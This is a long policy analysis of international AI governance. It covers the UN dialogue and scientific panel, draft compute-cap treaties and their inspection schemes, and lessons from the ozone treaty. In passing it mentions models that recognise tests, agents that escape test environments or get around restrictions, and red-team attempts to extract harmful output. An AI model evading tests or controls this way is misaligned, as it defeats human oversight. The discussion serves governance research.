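*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, gives a lawyers' reading of the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded AI governance in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Countries said very little about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. Most of the statements shared the theme of access to the technology, and the lawyers think the Dialogue could produce real commitments there.

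On that evidence, the findings about safeguards had the least effect on the governments they were meant for. But Tanner and colleagues record that some participants in a later policy forum thought the preliminary report had widened the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others at the forum found the Geneva discussion abstract and the next steps unclear.

### What governments can agree on in 2027

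The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair it. They have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. New York University's Center on International Cooperation explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that these understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. It urges the co-chairs to use the scientific panel's work to guide both the talks and the Dialogue.

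The resolution does not require them to do so. It directs them to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from others involved, but does not mention the experts' reports. If the 2027 report again comes out five days before the meeting, it will be too late to shape talks that need months of preparation. The thematic briefs could inform those talks in time, because the experts decide when to publish them.

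Governments could also ask the panel for narrower answers, like those the ozone treaty's panels give. The experts have offered to take on new tasks that member states set, so governments could request, for example, a yearly estimate of the compute needed to match an older AI model. The briefs the experts have published or announced so far cover broader subjects.

A third Dialogue is uncertain. The resolution calls for a meeting every year but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe understood the mandate to cover just one more. The participants also doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. China is promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

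### From a finding to a rule

Suppose the 2027 report shows that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The experts present this finding in New York in May. The diplomats chairing the meeting may mention it in their summary, and governments may refer to it when they review the Compact in September, but no one at any of these stages can change a threshold.

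The European Commission and South Korea's government could change their AI rules under powers they already have, and California's Department of Technology could pass the finding on to the Legislature. But all three could have acted earlier on the published research the experts summarised. The finding may reach regulators fastest through Bengio, who sits on the EU scientific panel.

A UN finding would still make it harder for a government to claim that the evidence was missing or came only from its rivals. It would help most where officials cannot judge the research themselves, which the experts report is the case in most countries, including many rich ones. But the governments with compute thresholds to update are mainly those that already have their own specialists.

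## Which draft AI treaties join a scientific body to adjustable limits?

The UN Panel can report that a limit on AI is too high, but nobody has to lower it. Several researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties in which such a finding could change a limit that binds every member, though none is in force. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI's draft would let one official lower the limit for all members immediately, at least for a month.

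### Four drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban models that take more than 10^24 FLOP to train and require governments to regulate those above 10^21 FLOP.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the United States and China in charge. Developers could not train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. A sister draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits but a council of 15 states. It was published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

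*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty with no automatic ban. Models above a threshold would go through audits. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could have a model's development paused if they found the risk unacceptable.

| | Compute cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) | US–China draft (2025) | 15-member draft |
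|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training above | 10^24 FLOP | No automatic ban | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight above | 10^21 FLOP | Number left open | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Who changes the limits | An agency still to be negotiated | AI safety institutes | A technical body, under a US–China council | A technical secretariat, under the council |
| Vote | Not specified | Not specified | Either country can block | Majority, if 24 hours bring no consensus |
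| Fastest change | Not specified | Not specified | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days |
| Notice to leave | 6 months | Not specified | 12 months | 12 months |

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would halt frontier development. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much compute, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same compute. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation would start at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference, so negotiators would probably have to revise whatever figure they picked.

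The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a company that trained with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers could argue that its operations didn't count. Scher and colleagues close that loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or all operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Under Miotti's treaty, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The text has no voting rule and no date on which a new limit would take effect. An international agency would eventually adjust the limits, but members would first have to negotiate its creation. Until then, members could agree at a review that the limit was too high but have no agreed way to lower it.

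Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes decide the threshold, and the institutes could use other measures alongside compute. They don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement. They consider China essential to the treaty, but China had no official national institute when they wrote, only five organisations that together did similar work.

Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed procedure. A technical body proposes changes to the limits, and the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, where "inaction poses a security risk", the body's Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Other members have no vote, though they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

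In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the Director-General has the same emergency power, but the 15-member council decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, without a veto, and the members elect the other ten. Changing the treaty itself is harder, because any member state can block an amendment recommended by the council by rejecting it within 90 days. If none does, the amendment passes, which would avoid the long wait for ratifications that the ozone treaty's amendments need.

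All four drafts allow limits to rise or fall, though not equally easily. Miotti expects the limits to fall as algorithms improve, and would let the agency lift the ban only on "compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The emergency power in the two later drafts suits only tightening, since it is hard to see how keeping a strict limit for another month could be a security risk. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt altogether, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

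None of the drafts sets a standard of proof for lowering a limit. In both MIRI-style drafts, the evidence would come mainly from the technical body's own tests on models that developers must declare. The body could demand the model itself, which neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report's writers can do, but it would keep the detailed results secret unless the Director-General thought releasing them might reduce the risk of extinction. The ozone treaty's panels report to all the parties, who then decide. Under the MIRI-style drafts, the same body would run the tests, propose the change and, in an emergency, make it, while most members would see a summary at best.

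### Models from arms control

Miotti drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier draft AI treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a longer list of arms agreements. Their precedent for a numerical cap is a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below what states already have.

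They mention the Montreal Protocol, but as an example of Congress changing domestic law to carry out a treaty. They use the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes, to illustrate the difference between amending a treaty and updating its technical details. The Montreal Protocol's power to adjust limits would also have been an obvious precedent, and a better tested one for limits that need repeated updating.

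*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's oversight meets international standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Scholefield and colleagues report that the plan would apply from 10^24 FLOP, and that possible models for the organisation include the bodies that manage internet addresses and those that write industrial standards. If the organisation tightened its standards, a country would presumably have to follow or lose its certificate, which would hurt its exporters. The ozone treaty's trade bans put similar pressure on reluctant states.

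### A dangerous model below the limit

Suppose that a company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit. Under the 15-member draft, events could go like this:

1. The company's government reports the run before it starts and hands over the code and an estimate of the compute. If the agency does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days, the run can go ahead.
2. The agency tests the finished model and finds that it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. It can immediately order a pause to all training runs of that kind.
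3. The same day, the Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The new limit binds every member for 30 days.
4. The council looks for consensus for 24 hours and then votes. Eight votes are enough if all 15 members take part. Ten members make a quorum, in which case six votes are enough.
5. If the council approves, the new limit stays. If it refuses, the old one returns.

A lasting limit could therefore follow about a day after the test result. Under the ozone treaty, the two six-month notice periods alone take a year, and the panels' work can add another year.

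In this example, if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a developer could reproduce the dangerous ability with 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 5.6 × 10^22 after two. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would still cover such a model after one year, but after the full two-year cycle it would be too high on the day it took effect. The bigger problem with waiting is that other companies could train similar models in the meantime.

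Under the US–China draft, the Director-General could lower the limit just as fast, but it would go back up after 30 days if either country withheld approval. Either country might stop the change sooner by using its general veto over the technical body. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would make a limit that is too high equally hard to lower. If the dangerous model were American, the US government would have the strongest commercial reason to withhold approval.

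Under either draft, lowering the limit would leave the company with its model, because the limits apply to training and not to use. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, governments also need controls on running it, which would be more invasive.

The second problem is that the limits depend on each other. Both drafts leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside the monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, it would reach the new limit of 10^23 in about 73 days. The Director-General could use the same emergency power to halve the permitted cluster size, which would double the time, but inspectors would then have to find smaller groups of chips.

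### Can inspectors find the chips?

A limit on training is only as effective as the checks on it. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell harmless computing from dangerous computing. A data centre used to answer users' questions may contain the same chips as one used to train a new model.

Scher and colleagues reply that AI chips are unusually easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. The drafts add short-notice inspections, whistleblower protection and, in the US–China version, separate checks by both countries' intelligence services.

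Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By their figures, 100 hidden H100s could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in under four months. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty would stop the huge training runs that produce today's leading models, but a government could probably exceed the limit by a small margin.

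A small breach would become more serious as algorithms improved, so both drafts also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits useful, because efficiency gains could otherwise make even ordinary home computers dangerous. They think the ban would be workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But they admit that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice, and new ideas in AI can come from groups that small.

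### What would a state give up?

Under the US–China draft, a training run above 10^22 FLOP in a member state would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Members would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If any country, member or not, seemed to be developing superintelligence, others could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort.

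Scher and colleagues answer that states have accepted much of this before. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites, and the United States places resident inspectors in its own commercial nuclear plants. Military and intelligence facilities could have less intrusive checks. They argue that governments would attack a project they saw as a mortal threat in any case, so it is better to write down the conditions for using force. Their draft requires an attacker to publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended.

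The nuclear comparison is weaker on withdrawal. A country can leave the ozone treaty with a year's notice and keep its factories. Under this draft, it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment during its year of notice, and could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find a precedent for these measures, which they want because one departure could restart the race. But a government that could not keep its chips if it left would think much harder before joining, and would have good reason to demand a real vote on the limits, which only two countries have in this draft.

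### Power over an industry

The technical body could demand a company's code and data, pause its training runs and decide which training methods the company may use. In the 15-member draft, governments can appeal against long delays in approving a run, but companies cannot.

Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) argues that a compute cap would let "the vast majority of AI innovation" continue. Scher and colleagues likewise say that companies could keep running existing models and that the technical body could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars. Few hobbyists would come near the limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

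Miotti's claim was easier to defend in 2023, when few models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 by the middle of 2025, and they concede that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The better defence is that the treaty intends these costs. Readers who accept their estimate of the danger will think this justified, but others will find the treaty far too strict, however carefully it limits the Director-General's power.

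Governments could also use the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers and openness as safeguards. Their argument supports the treaty over an unregulated race, but not over a milder treaty such as that of Scholefield and colleagues, which would need far less surveillance.

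### Would governments sign?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett published the proposal again in July 2026, they still saw no political will for it. Some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review would set treaties aside for now and strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions instead.

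MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will is often missing until a crisis, near miss or public pressure suddenly produces it, so governments should have a treaty text ready. Scholefield and colleagues also expect people to respond mainly to concrete harm, and want companies to report incidents so that the evidence reaches the public. Neither argument shows that a crisis would lead to this kind of treaty. Frightened governments might cooperate, or they might spend more on their own AI programmes to avoid depending on a rival.

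MIRI also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of large training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits, while testing ways to verify them. The early steps would be useful even if the treaty never followed, because a regulator with advance notice of the largest runs would no longer have to rely on outside estimates. But the United States voted against even a UN panel that can only write reports, so it is unlikely to consent to Chinese inspectors in American data centres soon.

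## Would the full ozone design work for AI?

The ozone treaty's expert panels and adjustable limits have a longer record than anything in the draft AI treaties. Copying them makes sense only if they helped the treaty succeed, and people who know its history disagree about that. In a discussion under Dlal's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor calls ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading guide to AI, because a few factories made the chemicals and substitutes were easy to find. Others treat the treaty as a model. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, discusses its lessons for controlling AI.

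Only 24 countries signed the ozone treaty at first, as Benedick (1999), the chief American negotiator, points out in *Contrasting Approaches*. The podcast's introduction wrongly has all 198 signing in 1987. A treaty with 24 signatures and a 50 per cent cut in CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer. Explaining the treaty's success therefore means explaining both why governments signed in 1987 and why they later tightened the limits and almost every other country joined.

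### Why governments signed

The expert panels cannot explain the signing, because UNEP began to organise them only in 1988, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels*. Earlier expert advice had, if anything, hindered an agreement. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Parson, 2002) describes two American studies from 1979 that estimated how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs at any price. The Rand Corporation estimated 25 per cent and a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated 50 per cent, although by 1996 the limit for industrialised countries was zero. Both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult and costly, and campaigners for deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to contradict them.

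Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, gives economics more weight than science. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1977, and American producers complained that this gave their European rivals an unfair advantage. Grundmann thinks this may be why the American producers became more open to international controls from 1986, while European producers still resisted. Benedick gives more credit to scientists, UNEP's head Mustafa Tolba, and an American diplomatic campaign that isolated the reluctant Europeans.

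The two also disagree about substitutes. Grundmann writes that cheap ones were becoming available, while Benedick writes that almost none existed in 1987. Parson's account partly reconciles them. Spray cans were the one large use where substitution was easy, and the United States had already made the switch. For refrigeration, foams and electronics, most of the substitutes came after the treaty.

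### Why the limits kept tightening

The panels deserve much more credit for the second half of the story. Parson finds that the technology panel, whose members came mostly from companies that used the chemicals, often reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed. Its judgments usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious.

The panels finished their first assessment before the London meeting of June 1990, where the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Benedick attributes both that decision and the faster schedule agreed at Copenhagen in 1992 to the experts' findings. He adds that when negotiations stalled, the parties would ask the panels for a new technical analysis of the options.

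At London, the adjustment rule mattered more for its reach than for its speed. It bound every party, while an amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. There would have been time for ratification, because the new CFC schedule was no stricter than the old one until 1995. At Copenhagen, speed mattered too. In November 1992 the parties cut the CFC limit to 25 per cent from January 1994, and the change became law in September 1993. The London Amendment, which needed ratification, had taken until 1992 to enter into force, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). If the Copenhagen limit had also taken about two years, it would have become law late in 1994, months after it was supposed to apply.

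However, companies cut their use of the chemicals faster than the law required, so the regulations almost appeared "superfluous", in Parson's words. But he also finds that companies were preparing for the limits they expected as well as those already in force. If so, the rule was valuable partly because it made tighter limits believable. A compute threshold that nobody has ever changed gives AI developers no such reason to prepare for tighter limits.

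The panel also failed at times, even though its procedure never changed. When companies believed they could block further controls, they put little serious effort into the panel's work, and the reports were technically weak. When a finding could bring particular companies large gains or losses, participants withheld information. An AI body with the same rules could fail for either reason.

### Trade limits and money

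The adjustment rule binds only states that have joined the treaty and does nothing to make others join. The treaty got them to join by restricting members' trade with non-members, both in the chemicals and in products made with them. By one count, only 15 manufacturers made the chemicals, so non-members had fewer places to buy them as the manufacturers' governments joined.

The Multilateral Fund, created at the London meeting, pays developing countries the "incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million without them, the fund covers the extra $2 million. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center, which considers the money critical to bringing in more states, including China. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run the fund. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes and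 a majority in each group, so the seven donors cannot pass one without the support of at least four recipients.

Developing countries played almost no role in the 1987 negotiations over the ozone treaty, but they did play one afterwards, contrary to Grundmann's claim that they played none. Benedick recalls that India expanded its CFC production during the ten-year grace period, hoping to supply the rest of the developing world. Its neighbours switched to newer technology instead, and India was left with factories it did not need. The IPCC's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* reports that the new methods also spread through a yearly conference and trade fair, where engineers presented papers on how their companies had eliminated the chemicals.

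The advanced chip is AI's closest equivalent to a restricted chemical. Its supply is even more concentrated than that of CFCs, with one dominant manufacturer, TSMC. A reply in the forum discussion points out that the developers are concentrated too. It places all the frontier laboratories in one country, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones.

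AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI lacks "excludable inputs", meaning ingredients that suppliers can keep from others. The objection holds for published methods and downloadable models, but much less for the tens of thousands of chips that the largest training runs need. A trade limit on chips could therefore put pressure on a state that wanted to train a frontier model, but it would not stop that state from using a model that somebody else had released. The ozone treaty's ban on products made with the chemicals would be unworkable for AI, since companies use AI to make almost everything.

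An AI fund would also serve a different purpose from the ozone fund. Most countries could not afford a frontier training run, so they would give up little by accepting a limit, and the fund would have few incremental costs to repay. At the UN, their governments asked for computing power, skills and a share in the benefits of AI. A fund could offer these in return for joining, as the ozone fund offered new refrigerator factories. It would do little to persuade the United States or China, whose companies would bear most of the cost of any limit.

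### Acting before the proof

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions for the ozone treaty's success: a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that dealt with who would pay. It also warns that AI moves faster than the ozone problem did, involves more kinds of actors, and has more immediate effects on competition.

The scientific consensus was weaker in 1987 than people now remember. Benedick writes that throughout the negotiations nobody had evidence that CFCs had depleted the ozone layer, or that anyone had been harmed as a result. The case for controls rested on chemical theory and computer models. Scientists advised the negotiators not to rely on the hole over Antarctica, because it might have had another cause and had shrunk in 1986. *World Ozone Day*, from the German development research institute IDOS, also describes the science of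 the time as inconclusive.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of catastrophe before governments limit AI, but it applies only to the first step. The ozone models predicted something measurable, and measurements had confirmed the losses by the time the parties agreed on a full phase-out. AI has no equivalent of the ozone layer's thickness. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, or count how often agents get around a restriction, but these results do not give a probability of losing control.

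Grundmann distinguishes "tame" problems, which have a recognisable solution, from "wicked" ones, where people dispute even what success would mean. He considers climate change wicked and ozone tame, because everyone could agree to aim for returning chlorine in the atmosphere to its old level. AI risk as a whole looks wicked by this test. Some parts are much tamer, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, and an ozone-style procedure has the best chance with those.

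### No substitute for capability

People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, and any safe gas that did so was an acceptable substitute for CFCs. AI customers pay for capability, which is often also what makes a model dangerous. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to halt advanced AI development outside a single international project, cites the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. The example is awkward because HFCs are greenhouse gases, which countries later had to bring under control through the Kigali Amendment. Some AI uses have safer substitutes; for example, a hospital may need only a narrow tool for reading scans. But a company that wants a model to automate its research has no such substitute.

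Safeguards are a closer parallel. They let a developer sell much the same capability with less danger, just as a new coolant let a factory sell much the same refrigerator. Many AI risks still lack good safeguards, but most uses of CFCs also lacked substitutes in 1987. Benedick calls the treaty "technology forcing" because its limits made companies look for solutions. The telecommunications companies Northern Telecom and AT&T found cheaper and more effective ways to clean microchips than using CFCs.

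AI developers might respond to a deadline in the same way, at least where engineers can tell whether they have succeeded. Engineers can check whether a microchip is clean, but no comparable test shows whether a model will still follow its instructions in a situation nobody has tried, particularly if the model can recognise tests. A deadline for solving that problem could just lead developers to claim a solution that nobody can verify.

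### Limits that cut and limits that sort

Cutting CFC production directly reduced the amount that could reach the ozone layer. A compute threshold determines which companies must test, report and protect their models, so it makes the public safer only if those duties work. Quick changes to a threshold are therefore worth less than quick changes to a limit on CFC production.

The ozone limits also had an obvious end point, zero. An AI threshold may need to go up or down, depending on its purpose. Governments could still copy the procedure, since it was used at the 2018 Quito meeting to loosen the rules, but they would have to argue each time about whether to raise or lower the threshold, as well as about the number.

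A cap on training compute, as in the draft treaties, is closer to an ozone limit because it forbids something. Finke's plan for ending such a cap borrows from the two stages of ozone diplomacy. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. He argues that AI moves too fast for that order, so the cap should apply from the first day and governments should decide later when to relax it. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse.

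The last part is a weakness because a government that wanted the cap to end could block both the conditions and the extension. Under the ozone treaty, a limit stays in force until the parties change it, so a government that refuses to agree gains nothing by waiting. Finke suggests that agreement from only some signatories might be enough, which would help if no single government could veto the result. He also expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions, whether or not that serves the conditions' purpose.

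### Four years is too long

Finke considers speed the crucial difference, apart from the scale of the danger. But the treaty's four-year interval between major assessments is only a maximum, and the parties consult the technology panel in between. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025) describes delegates using the panel's latest report to draft decisions that month and discussing how to reorganise the panel.

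The notice periods are a bigger problem, but negotiators could shorten them. Suppose that an AI panel had three months to report, about as long as the UN Panel took over its first report, and that the parties allowed one month's notice before a meeting and one after it. At the growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for the largest training run and threefold for efficiency:

| | Ozone timetable (24 months) | Shortened timetable (5 months) |
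|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest training run | 25 times | 2 times |
| Compute needed for a given capability | falls to a ninth | falls by a little over a third |

Regulators could allow for changes of the second size when choosing the number. This would leave governments less time to consult their own experts and companies, which would hurt small countries most. Companies would also need some protection from rules that change during a training run.

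### Rivals who want the same thing

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against binding AI treaties in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. Their case would apply to an ozone-style treaty, though they do not discuss ozone. They argue that countries that control AI will gain power over those that do not, so a rival would sign and then cheat. Checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that states and companies would be very unlikely to grant. They want the United States to keep its lead and accept no binding limits.

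The ozone treaty offers only a partial reply. The United States and the Soviet Union were still Cold War rivals when their space agencies began to cooperate on ozone research, and the Soviets dropped their opposition to strong controls at Montreal. But neither government expected CFCs to decide which of them would dominate the other. Even with these lower stakes, some producers cheated. In 2018, eight years after the ban, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising, and investigators traced them to illegal production in China. Scientists could find the breach because the gas showed up in the air, but an illegal training run leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to look for the chips.

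Aaron Scher of MIRI, who wants a treaty to stop superintelligence, cites the CFC ban among his precedents, but only to show that governments have done something similar before. He warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal or that anyone already knows how to make one work.

McBride and Thierer's objection is much stronger against a cap on capability, which would require a state to give up an advantage, than against common safeguards. If American and Chinese developers both protect their models from criminals, neither country falls behind, and neither government wants a terrorist group to have help with a biological weapon. McBride and Thierer's doubts about access also look too broad now that five American developers have agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, although no company has offered the same to Chinese inspectors.

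### What can be done by when?

Parson wrote his history to make a point about climate policy that applies at least as well to AI. Governments hesitate because they are unsure how bad the danger is, but also because they are unsure what it would cost to act. If cutting emissions were clearly cheap and easy, he argues, they would agree on large cuts despite their doubts about the climate. The Safety Report and the UN Panel mostly study the danger. A technology panel for AI would study the other half of the problem, with questions such as these:

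- By what date could every developer above the threshold protect its model weights against a well-funded criminal group, and what would it cost?
- How long can the best filters withstand determined attempts to get help with a weapon, and how much legitimate biology do they block?
- How soon could developers reliably detect an agent that has left its test environment?

Finke describes an experiment that shows what an answer might look like. Researchers had well-rewarded testers spend a combined 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system. The testers often succeeded, but none did so on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

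A panel might conclude from such results that every large developer could pass the closed test now, but would need another year to survive a month of public attack. Regulators could then require the closed test at once and set a date for the month of public attack. The required number of days would work much more like an ozone limit than a compute threshold does, because more days would mean a stricter requirement, and a developer that met it would have a safer product.

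### Getting the companies to come

Companies hold most of the evidence such a panel would need. Morse and colleagues say industry professionals have "unparalleled information" about what AI can do and how it can go wrong, and think they would share more of it if the meetings were regular. Negotiators distrusted the CFC producers after years of obstruction and kept them off the ozone panel until 1990. The panel could begin without them because the companies that used the chemicals understood the alternatives. AI has no equally well-informed group of users. A bank or a hospital knows what problems it causes when a filter refuses a harmless request, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, so an AI panel would need the developers from the start.

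Parson's history suggests they would come for help with rules they could not avoid. The ozone panel began work shortly after governments had agreed to halve CFC use. Companies that faced the cut wanted to know how to manage it, and the working groups brought together more expertise than even the largest of them had in-house. Participants also had protection from antitrust law, which can otherwise stop competitors from making joint plans. The 1979 studies, done without the threat of such a cut, got vague and gloomy advice about what was possible, and an AI panel set up before governments imposed firm duties would probably get the same. The EU has made a start by placing duties on the largest developers.

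Competition is the harder problem, because AI developers guard their training methods closely and Parson found that experts shared what they knew only when no company's fate depended on the answer. The panel should start with subjects where sharing does developers little competitive harm, such as model theft, filters and incident reporting. A developer gains little when criminals steal a rival's model and use it for attacks that frighten customers across the industry. More efficient training would be a bad subject, because developers compete on it and better methods would help them get under a compute threshold.

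### Keeping the advice honest

An industry panel can be biased towards one company as well as towards doing nothing. The ozone panel guarded against this mainly by putting people with similar knowledge but opposing interests in the same group. Makers of substitutes wanted a quick transition, the companies that would pay for it wanted a slower one, and each side had the expertise to expose the other's exaggerations.

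For AI, the most important division is probably between companies that keep their models on their own servers and companies that publish the weights. Companies that host their own models can monitor every user and tighten a filter overnight, but those that publish weights can do neither once people have downloaded the model. A working group made up only of hosting companies might declare constant monitoring "feasible" for everyone, which would outlaw their competitors' products, while a group made up only of companies that publish weights might declare it impossible. The group would need both, along with security specialists, business customers and academics who could follow the technical argument. Members should publish their financial interests and stay out of any decision about their own employer's product.

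Governments would also have to leave the expert advice unedited. The ozone panels' advice went to the parties "unedited and uncensored", according to *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023). The Belfer Center's *The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (Schick, 2016) considers this one of the technology panel's advantages over the IPCC, along with its size. At the time, the panel had 18 members from 12 countries, chosen mainly for their expertise and without strict regional balance.

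That lack of quotas may be hard to repeat. Schick, a former American climate negotiator, recalls that governments failed to create a similar panel for the climate talks in the 1990s because they could not agree on how to balance its membership. An AI panel chosen purely for expertise would consist largely of Americans and Chinese, and other governments would object with good reason. Small working groups on single subjects, under a more representative panel that checked their reports, might provide both expertise and balance.

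Birmpili, who ran the Ozone Secretariat, leaves open whether the treaty's structure can work outside environmental policy. The technology panel is the part most worth trying, because a few governments could set one up without a treaty and no existing AI body has that job. For dangers that governments already accept are real, such as stolen weights, a panel would help regulators more than another report on the risk. It would help much less in deciding whether developers should build a far more capable model at all. The panel might report that nobody knows how to control such a model and that no date for a solution is realistic. Governments would still need the best available estimate of the danger to decide whether to allow the model anyway.
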